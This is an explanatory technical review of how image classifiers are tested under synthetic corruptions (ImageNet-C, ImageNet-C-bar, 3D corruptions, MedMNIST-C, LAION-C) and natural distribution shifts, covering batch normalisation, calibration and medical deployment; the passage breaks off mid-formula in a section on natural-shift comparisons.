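# Image Classifiers Under Common Corruptions: Benchmark Scores, Deployment Reliability and Test-Time Normalisation

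## Corruption benchmarks, batch normalisation and the kinds of shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all are now neural networks. Developers train the classifier on labelled pictures (the source data) and test it on other pictures from the same collection. In use, it receives pictures from elsewhere (the target data), which tend to differ for reasons nobody planned for, such as a cheaper camera, fog or a scanner from another manufacturer. Accuracy often drops, and a hospital or car maker would want to know by how much before deploying the system.

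A widely used way to estimate the drop is to corrupt test images deliberately. A common corruption is a degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, that leaves an image's correct label unchanged and is not tuned to fool a particular model. A model that classifies corrupted images accurately gets a good benchmark score, which readers often take as a sign that it will work reliably in deployment.

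Researchers have studied what a corruption score predicts about a model's behaviour under differences that the benchmark leaves out. They have also studied how much of the lost accuracy a model can recover by recomputing certain averages inside the network from the incoming images, which takes little computation. The answers may well differ between everyday photographs and medical images.

### ImageNet-C and its score

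Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote 15 algorithms that each imitate one kind of degradation:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
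- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million test images. Where possible, the corruptions include random variation, so no two images have the same fog.

The benchmark has four additional corruptions, one for each family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation). Developers may use these to tune a method, since tuning on the 15 test corruptions would inflate the score. Researchers are also discouraged from training on the 15 and should declare it if they do. They may train with other distortions, including uniform noise, but this is fairly similar to Gaussian noise, one of the 15, so the training and test corruptions are not completely separate.

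Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier f gives the right label for a corrupted image, averaged over corruptions. In this definition f takes a single image, and in the usual evaluation a fixed network likewise labels each image on its own. However, the protocol does not explicitly ban methods that use many test images together. The benchmark's layout gives such methods an advantage, because every image in a test run has the same corruption at the same severity.

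To turn 75 error rates into one number, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the model with AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. Write E(s, c) for the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = (E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)) / (A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)),

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps hard corruptions from swamping easy ones. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, two of the 15 terms come out as follows (its error rates follow from the published ratios):

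Under brightness corruption, the classifier's average error is 32.2% against AlexNet's 56.5%, so its corruption error (CE) is 32.2 / 56.5 = 57%. Under Gaussian noise, its average error is 70.9% against AlexNet's 88.6%, so its CE is 70.9 / 88.6 = 80%.

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% over all 15 corruptions. This figure measures its errors relative to AlexNet's. Converted to an ordinary error rate, it means that ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 23.9% of the clean ones.

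A model's mCE can also fall simply because the model is more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore report a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before taking the ratio. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 loses 47 percentage points from its clean accuracy and AlexNet loses 45, so by this measure the newer network degrades slightly more. ResNet-50's relative mCE over all corruptions is 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better general accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. General accuracy does not explain every difference between models, however. DenseNet-121, which connects its layers differently, has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4%).

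The designers expected that progress on such a varied set "should indicate general robustness gains", which is a hypothesis about pictures outside the set. In their survey *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) defend the benchmarks as a basis for comparing models but grant that synthetic corruptions may not cover real-world variation. Researchers have built further sets, including one with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals.

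### Batch normalisation

The repair in the second question works on a component that ResNet-50 and many other networks share. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer produces a number of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed to rescale every channel to a standard range, chiefly to make training faster. For a value x in one channel the computation has two steps:

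x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)
y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The learned weights γ and β let the network rescale and shift the standardised value, or undo the standardisation if that helps with the task. The next part of the network receives y.

During training, the network processes pictures in small batches and computes μ and σ² afresh from each batch, pooling over all the pictures and all positions in the grid. A batch of 32 pictures with a 14 × 14 grid supplies 6,272 values for each channel. The output for one picture therefore depends on which other pictures share its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy regarded this as useful in training, where the randomness helps against overfitting, but undesirable afterwards, when the same picture should always get the same answer. At prediction time they use the frozen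 statistics, which are averages of μ and σ² gathered over many training batches. With both fixed, the operation reduces to multiplying each value by one constant and adding another.

Frozen statistics describe the source data, and they can go stale. Suppose a channel had mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in training, and a new camera pushes its mean up to 6. A perfectly typical value now leaves the first step as 1 instead of 0, and every later layer receives inputs off the range it learned to handle. Test-time normalisation replaces the frozen statistics, wholly or partly, with statistics computed on unlabelled target images, and trains no weights. The idea is as old as the technique: Ioffe and Szegedy closed their paper with a plan to investigate whether recomputing the means and variances would help a network generalise to new data. (Their title speaks of "internal covariate shift", by which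 they mean the drift of a layer's inputs in the course of training. It is a different thing from the covariate shift between source and target data described below.)

Some networks have no such statistics to replace. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) compute the mean and variance from all the values in a layer for a single input, using the same calculation in training and in use. In *Group Normalization*, Wu and He (2018) divide a layer's channels into groups (32 groups by default) and normalise each group within one picture. Both methods apply the two-step formula above and differ from batch normalisation only in which values they pool. Both compute new statistics for each picture instead of storing population statistics, so a change of camera cannot make the statistics out of date, although it can still harm the network in other ways.

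Wu and He developed group normalisation because batch normalisation depends on large batches. When they trained ResNet-50 with 32 images on each processor, the error on ImageNet was 23.6% with batch normalisation and 24.1% with group normalisation. With two images on each processor, the error rose to 34.7% with batch normalisation and stayed at 24.1% with group normalisation. They varied the batch size during training, so their experiment does not directly measure the effect of small batches at test time. However, they attribute the rise in error to poor estimates of mean and variance from few images, and test-time normalisation may have the same problem.

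### Three ways in which the target can differ

A classifier estimates P(Y|X), the probability of label Y given image X. That estimate may or may not still be right on the target data, depending on how the target differs from the source. The literature classifies these differences by which probabilities change.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), differs between source and target, while the relation of image to label, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, so that the same organs appear with different contrast, or a dog classifier trained on sunny holiday photographs may be used at dusk. The assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed is somewhat idealised. Dense fog does not change the correct label for a photograph of a dog, but it leaves less evidence for that label in the image, and no adjustment to the network can restore detail that the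 camera never recorded.

Authors disagree about what covariate shift includes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses it to cover differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) distinguish population shift, where the patients' anatomy differs, from acquisition shift, where the device or protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy. They equate only population shift with covariate shift, and only roughly. The distinction seems useful for judging any method that standardises image statistics, because a colour cast from a new scanner should be removed, but the smaller brains of an older group of patients may be information that the diagnosis needs.

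In prevalence shift, also called label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change while the distribution of images within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose an app that tells cats from dogs is trained on equal numbers of each, then used at a boarding kennel where one animal in fifty is a cat. By Bayes' rule, the correct value of P(Y|X) for the same picture also changes. If a blurry animal was equally likely to be a cat or a dog in training, it is now very probably a dog.

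The medical counterpart is screening for a rare disease. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, organised a competition called RARE25 on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that occasionally leads to cancer. Of the 3,095 pictures in the public training set, 158 showed early neoplasia. For the final score, the organisers resampled their hidden test pictures to 100 normal ones for each with neoplasia, their estimate of the ratio in routine surveillance. If a detector catches 90% of neoplasias and correctly clears 90% of normal pictures, nine in ten of its alarms are correct when the classes are equal in size, but only about one in twelve is correct at 100 to 1. Several of the 11 teams separated the two classes well overall, yet for most of them the share of correct alarms at 90% sensitivity was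 low. This result does not isolate the effect of prevalence shift, because rarity lowers the share of correct alarms even for a system trained on the right proportions, and because the test pictures came from 12 centres while the training pictures came from two.

In the remaining case, the relation between image and label changes, so the same picture should get a different label. A photograph of a round, black-and-white ball is a "football" in Britain and a "soccer ball" in the United States. In medicine, as Castro and colleagues describe, hospitals in one project may follow slightly different grading scales, or senior radiologists may label the data in one place and trainees in another. They see no clear remedy short of recalibrating labels or having people annotate part of the data again. If only the labelling convention has changed, the pictures are the same as before, so the problem cannot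 be detected from unlabelled pictures, and test-time normalisation cannot correct it. Castro and colleagues treat separately the case in which a disease appears differently in the anatomy of the new patients, and they hold that this too cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the appearance changed.

Real target datasets mix these kinds of shift. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) uses a dermatology source set of consumer-camera images from clinics in the United States and a target set from a tele-dermatology service in Australia and New Zealand. The two sets differ in devices, patients, seasons and disease frequencies. Shifts also arise from how people assemble data, without any change in the world. For example, a team that balances its classes to make training easier creates a prevalence shift.

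ImageNet-C tests only covariate shift. It uses the same photographs as the clean validation set, with the same labels in the same proportions, and alters only the pixels. Even a perfect mCE therefore wouldn't show how a classifier handles changes in prevalence or labelling conventions. Within covariate shift, the benchmark covers only 15 corruption algorithms from an open-ended range. An unmodelled shift is a difference between training and deployment data that neither the training augmentations nor the benchmark represents. Many unmodelled shifts are natural shifts, which arise from how people collected real images rather than from an algorithm that alters them.

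### What reliability in use includes

A benchmark score averages over many pictures and counts right and wrong labels. Anyone who relies on a classifier needs more than that.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions B(m) in the bin:

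ECE = Σ (B(m) / n) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|, summed over the bins m = 1 … M.

If 48 of 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 are right, and 24 of 40 at confidence 0.6, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the predictions, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were markedly overconfident, and that networks with batch normalisation tended to be worse calibrated even where they were slightly more accurate, but they did not claim a cause. A model can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that assigns every scan the average rate of disease is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use it to tell which patients are more likely to be ill.

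A classifier calibrated on source data may also become miscalibrated after a shift. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical classification tasks, then removed images from some classes in held-out data to simulate places with different disease rates. Calibration error generally grew as the class proportions moved further from those of the balanced development data, up to the largest ratio tested, 10 to 1. Temperature scaling, the popular one-parameter correction that Guo and colleagues recommend, did not fix this. A correction that took the expected class proportions into account kept the error close to zero, and it required only an estimate of those proportions, not labelled images from the new site. Few developers seem to recalibrate their models. Of 53 publications that used any of the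 same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

Many medical systems raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold set in advance. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy cases below it. Research papers often instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can stay the same even when a system fails seriously. If a new scanner raises every score by the same amount, the cases keep their order and AUROC does not change, but more healthy patients score above the threshold and specificity falls. Godau and colleagues observed a related failure, in which thresholds tuned on development data were no longer the best ones once the class proportions changed.

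An average can also hide poor performance at particular sites or for particular groups of people. A system that is right 95% of the time in nine equally busy hospitals and 65% of the time in a tenth averages 92%, which is not its accuracy at any of them. This is a reason to report the result for the worst site or subgroup next to the mean. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis*, mention age, sex and ethnicity among the sources of difference between medical datasets, and note that images of children differ markedly from those of adults.

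Finally, a classifier has to keep working after it is approved. Hospitals replace equipment, treatments change what doctors see, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease that appears during a pandemic. Images in routine use lack verified labels, as Castro and colleagues point out, so performance after deployment is difficult or impossible to assess directly. A slow decline can go unnoticed until somebody collects confirmed diagnoses and compares them with the classifier's predictions.

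## Experiments with corruptions left out of the benchmark

When a network's error on ImageNet-C falls, it may have become better at classifying degraded images in general, or only images degraded much like those in the test. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, but developers can still train a network on distortions that look similar.

Distortions similar to those in the benchmark usually enter training through data augmentation, which alters pictures at random to add variety. Dan Hendrycks, who co-designed ImageNet-C, was also first author of the papers that introduced two of the best-known methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix makes several copies of a picture, puts each through a random chain of simple operations, such as shifting the picture sideways, and blends the results. It also penalises the network for giving different predictions for versions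 of the same picture. DeepAugment distorts a neural network's internal representation of the picture instead of the pixels. Developers usually exclude operations from their augmentations if they are also in the test.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used a small experiment to argue that this precaution may not be enough. They trained several networks, each with one kind of simple image operation, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained with geometric operations did much better than one trained on clean pictures, while those trained with colour operations did no better. This is probably because blending several slightly shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred.

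### Measuring how alike two distortions are

To test the idea on more than one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for resemblance. They trained a classifier on ordinary pictures and used the values in its last hidden layer, written g(x), as a description of picture x. A distortion t then has the description

f(t) = average over pictures x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)],

which is the average change that t causes in the classifier's internal values. The distance between two distortions is the straight-line distance between their descriptions.

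An augmentation method produces thousands of different alterations, so its average is a poor guide to what it contains. A method that sometimes adds noise and sometimes blurs has an average that resembles neither. Mintun and colleagues therefore drew 100,000 alterations from each method and kept only the distance from the closest one to the corruption in question:

MSD = minimum over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

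where c runs over random versions of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance (MSD). They chose the minimum because networks seem to learn a good deal from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures had fallen almost to zero.

They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between MSD and test error was above 0.6, and for impulse noise it was 0.90. The closer an augmentation came to a corruption, the better the network usually handled that corruption. The relation was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so resemblance as measured here does not fully explain the differences in test error.

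In a variant of the experiment, they used the augmented pictures only to compute new batch-normalisation statistics for an already trained network, not to train it. MSD still predicted the error, though less well. Part of the benefit of augmentation may therefore come from bringing the frozen statistics closer to those of corrupted images.

### A second set of corruptions, chosen to look different

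If resemblance explains much of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built such a set, ImageNet-C-bar, in four steps:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, at ten severities each.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, keeping only sets on which an ordinarily trained network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C (within 1%).
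3. For each corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance on average. Among these are plasma noise, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares, concentric sine waves, sparkles, and the ripples of light seen through water.

Without the second step, the most distant corruptions would tend to be the most destructive. The researchers also fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method score badly.

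The table gives ResNet-50's error in percent after different kinds of training, as a plain average over corruptions, not mCE. Gains are in percentage points relative to ordinary training. AutoAugment searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy on clean pictures. Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of other images, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and ANT trains a noise generator to produce the noise that most degrades the network's performance.

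| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
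| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new set AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about an eighth, which puts it behind even AutoAugment. This fits the mechanism, since Patch Gaussian adds one kind of noise and several ImageNet-C corruptions are noise. (The ANT and DeepAugment figures come from single networks published by other teams with different training settings, so small differences involving them mean little.)

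ImageNet-C-bar is not simply harder for every good model. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as more training data or a different architecture. Three made fewer errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one made practically the same number, and one made about a point more. Part of the drop could still be a selection effect, because developers publish the methods that happen to do well on the existing benchmark. That would be a different reason to doubt the original scores.

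Stylized-ImageNet fits this explanation less well. Its repainted pictures don't look like any of the corruptions, yet two thirds of the gain from training on them disappeared on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mostly helps against fine-grained distortions, which are rarer in the new set, but they did not test this.

The average for ImageNet-C-bar also depends heavily on which ten corruptions are in it. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on inverse sparkles. All the methods did well on blue-noise sampling, which looks like impulse noise to the human eye although the distance measure put it far away. Mintun and colleagues concede that the measure may have failed here. Without blue-noise sampling and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would lose nearly all their remaining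 gain over ordinary training, with errors of 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%. AugMix would still be about three points better than ordinary training.

So some robustness carries over, particularly from methods that produce many different alterations. Another experiment by Mintun and colleagues suggests why. Normal AugMix training on CIFAR-10 generates about five million different alterations, but a fixed random selection of roughly 1,000 worked equally well. Training only on the alterations closest to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about one point, and training only on the most distant ones lowered it by about five. A network therefore doesn't need to see alterations similar to a corruption often, so a method can cover a wide range. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a theory that instead emphasises how densely the altered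 pictures surround the original. In its experiments, every augmentation that kept some altered pictures close to the original beat ordinary training in overall robustness. The theory is compatible with the table, where every method has a positive gain on both sets, but it does not predict which corruptions a method will help with.

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions as data and reserving some for a final test. ImageNet-C's four tuning corruptions look too much like the main 15 to serve as an independent check, but researchers still use them as one. *BIRD* (2025) trains its teacher networks on the main 15, transfers their robustness to student networks, and tests the students on the other four. One of these, speckle noise, closely resembles the three kinds of noise in the main set. By contrast, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025)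 evaluates on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones, which provides more evidence.

### Corruptions that follow the scene

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, but most are not realistic. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) criticised ImageNet-C for ignoring how far objects are from the camera. Its motion blur smears a nearby face and a distant mountain equally, whereas in a real photograph taken from a moving camera, near objects smear more. They wrote 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance of each point from the camera or a three-dimensional model of the scene. These include blur from focusing too near or too far, camera movement, shadows, and objects partly hidden behind other objects.

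Their fog shows how distance enters. The value I(x) at pixel x of the foggy picture is

I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)),

where R is the clear picture, A the colour of the fog, d the distance and β the thickness of the fog. If β is 0.05 per metre, a car 10 metres away contributes 61% of its original brightness to the image and a house 60 metres away only 5%. The rest is fog.

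ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with another network and applied some of the 3D corruptions to the ImageNet validation set. Models with a good mCE on the 2D corruptions did markedly worse on the 3D ones. The general order of the models stayed similar, as expected since both sets include blur and noise, but there were exceptions. ANT is ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C but level with it on the 3D version, and adding DeepAugment to AugMix helps much less on the 3D version. Mintun and colleagues had found the same two changes with quite different corruptions, which makes it less likely that either is an accident of one test set.

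Most of their other experiments use networks that estimate the shape of a scene instead of naming its contents, but one of these directly measures how well training on flat corruptions transfers to 3D ones. Training with the ImageNet-C corruptions reduced a network's error on those same corruptions by 10%, from 6.43 to 5.78 on their scale, and its error on the 3D corruptions by 3%, from 6.13 to 5.94. Adding 3D augmentations to the training reduced the error on 3D corruptions further, to 5.42, although some of these augmentations were also in the test. Neither kind of training made a clear difference on ordinary photographs from an outside collection.

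### Medical images

In medicine, developers often know which faults to expect, so they could train against them. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a benchmark built around this idea. It covers 12 medical datasets and nine imaging modalities, from chest X-rays to pathology slides, with corruptions chosen for each. Slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, skin photographs get the black corners and overlaid characters that a dermatoscope's camera can leave, and ultrasound gets speckle noise. The severities and the score follow ImageNet-C, except that each class has equal weight in the error calculation, because some diseases are rare in the data.

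Models ranked differently on the corrupted medical images than on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 made about 31% more errors than AlexNet on the medical images, although it makes considerably fewer on ImageNet-C. Across the 12 datasets, ResNet-50's balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.2%, while that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with similar clean accuracy, fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. Di Salvo and colleagues think the small size of many medical training sets may be part of the reason.

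Di Salvo and colleagues also used their corruptions as augmentation for a smaller network, ResNet-18. Without augmentation, its average AUROC on the corrupted test pictures was 84.1%. Training with corruptions from the same library that produced the test pictures raised it by 9.2 points. They then repeated the experiment with one category left out of training, for example training on noise, colour and digital corruptions and testing on blur. The gain fell to 4.0 points, compared with 3.9 for RandAugment, a generic augmentation method not designed for medical images.

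More than half of the improvement therefore depended on having trained on the same category of fault as in the test. Across individual datasets, the left-out version beat RandAugment on five, tied on one and lost on six, so there is little sign that medical knowledge helps against faults nobody anticipated. The comparison slightly favours RandAugment, which alters brightness and contrast, so its training already included something like the colour corruptions. The 9.2 points are still useful to a laboratory that knows its slides collect air bubbles, because it has good reason to train on them. But the figure describes a hospital whose faults the developers guessed correctly and simulated faithfully, and quoting it as general robustness is a much stronger claim.

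MediMeta-C is a similar benchmark, but its corruptions are less specific to medical imaging. All seven (two blurs, two kinds of noise, brightness, contrast and pixelation) are types from ImageNet-C. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) used it to test whether 16 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can detect poor-quality medical images. Pixelation lowered the models' quality ratings by 21% on average, while brightness changes lowered them by less than 1%. Some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. The study did not test diagnosis, but its results suggest that such models may be unreliable for screening out poor images.

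### Training data from the web

Mintun and colleagues worried about augmentations that resemble the test corruptions. Since then, developers have moved to training sets of hundreds of millions of web images, many of which are already blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. Training on these images probably exposes a model to most ImageNet-C corruptions in some form, even though nobody intended it.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar input. They searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the benchmark's kinds of distortion. They also calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark.

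That benchmark, LAION-C, has six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, one shifts strips of it as in a digital glitch, one redraws it with vertical lines, one covers it with geometric shapes, one covers it with small stickers, and one lightens and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five intensities, and the task is to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat or chair. Nineteen students did the same task in a darkened laboratory.

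The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the intensities, for some of the models and for the students. Guessing would give about 6%.

| | All six distortions | Glitch | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (large vision transformer) | 67.5 | 70.8 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, pre-trained on LAION | 57.3 | 69.8 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 19.9 | 20.8 | 7.0 |
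| Best student | 55.2 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| Average student | 47.0 | 71.0 | 29.1 |

The best models do far better than ResNet-50 on distortions they have almost certainly never seen, so prior exposure to blur and compression can't fully explain the better ImageNet-C scores of recent models. However, pre-training on a large web collection doesn't guarantee the improvement. Among mid-sized transformers with nearly the same accuracy on clean ImageNet, one pre-trained on LAION scored 36.4%, while one trained only on a larger version of ImageNet scored 47.1%. They also differ in other ways, such as how finely they divide the image, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data.

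ImageNet-C still gives a rough idea of how models rank on the other benchmark. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six is ranked in the opposite order.

Li and colleagues find the results reassuring, but they also report that at the higher intensities, where the stickers cover around 90% of the object, the models that still answer correctly seem to rely on the little background still visible. Guessing from the background is reasonable on ImageNet, where fish tend to appear with water, but it would fail wherever objects and backgrounds are paired differently. The models' mistakes also agree only weakly with the students'.

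To check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify them, Li and colleagues trained the LAION model in the table further on the six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, which confirms that the task is possible. The result also repeats the problem with ImageNet-C, because a few hundred thousand suitable training pictures raised the score without any sign of wider robustness. Li and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

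The GPT-4o and Gemini versions tested date from 2024, and later models may do better. Developers have also kept reporting ImageNet-C results for new models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its general-purpose vision model has the best ImageNet-C result among the models compared, and also gives results on several naturally collected test sets.

Familiar corruptions still harm models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models from four families, including Qwen and Gemma, under 133 combinations of distortion and severity. Frosted-glass blur, one of the original 15 corruptions, lowered scores by about 8 percentage points on average even at its lowest severity. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from warping pictures and from enlarging reduced ones. How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how far a model's score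 fell.

Accuracy can also rise while a model becomes less reliable. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that mild corruption sometimes raised the accuracy of the 13 models they tested, partly because wrong answers happened to flip to right ones. Meanwhile, the models' probabilities for the possible answers became less trustworthy. The study used pictures selected because corruption changes the models' predictions on them, so its results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

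### Synthetic corruptions and real faults

All of these benchmarks use software to alter existing images. Some alterations are more realistic than others, but even the checks on realism rely largely on synthetic images. Kar and colleagues compared their out-of-focus pictures with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program, and found that a network's errors on the two agreed well (correlation 0.80). This shows that a simple simulation matches a more elaborate one. Di Salvo and colleagues took their list of faults from the medical literature but did not test whether robustness to a drawn air bubble correlates with robustness to a real one. Their benchmark, like ImageNet-C, applies one corruption at a time, whereas a photograph taken in poor light may well be dark, noisy and blurred at once.

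To find distortions for LAION-C that web-trained models had not seen, Li and colleagues had to invent ones that hardly any camera would produce. Such a test can show that a model copes with unfamiliar images, but a hospital or car maker is more interested in particular changes, such as a new scanner or low sun on a wet road.

Mintun and colleagues note that two earlier studies disagreed about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real photographs. They suggest that both could be right, because the gains would carry over where the synthetic corruption looks like the real fault and probably not elsewhere. They did not test this, which would require unaltered photographs.

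## Comparisons of many models on naturally collected images

Two studies tested classifiers on photographs that had not been digitally corrupted, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared about 200 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that robustness to synthetic changes usually did not carry over to natural shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) compared far fewer models in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and concluded that gains on ImageNet-C do carry over to some kinds of real image.

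### The natural test sets

Both groups worked mainly with networks trained on ImageNet, so most of their test sets contain real images of objects that are also ImageNet classes:

- ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose designers repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure.
- ObjectNet consists of crowdsourced photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
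- ImageNet-A contains web photographs from 200 classes, which its designers kept only if a ResNet-50 misclassified them.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust contain frames from videos, labelled with 30 and 24 broader classes.

Part of a classifier's accuracy drop on a new test set may come from the set itself. Taori and colleagues used sets whose labels people had reviewed, and they cite evidence that humans are about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Classifiers lose 11 to 14 percentage points between the two. However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found a statistical bias in how ImageNet-V2 was built and estimated the drop at 3.6% after correcting for it. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, although the bias probably matters less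 when comparing models.

### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The conditions included seven natural shifts, many corruptions, and adversarial attacks, which change pixels slightly to fool a particular model. They count 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, 86 with some measure meant to increase robustness, and 30 with substantially more training data. (These counts leave ten models unaccounted for.)

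Ranking models by accuracy on shifted pictures would, like mCE, mix up robustness with general accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model would rank higher because it is slightly more accurate on shifted pictures, even though it loses 14 points and the first loses only five.

Taori and colleagues therefore plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted set against its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and fitted a line to the models with ordinary training. They fitted it on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with log(p / (1 − p)) and so stretches the range near 100%. If x is a model's ordinary accuracy, the line gives the expected shifted accuracy β(x):

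log(β(x) / (1 − β(x))) = a + b log(x / (1 − x)),

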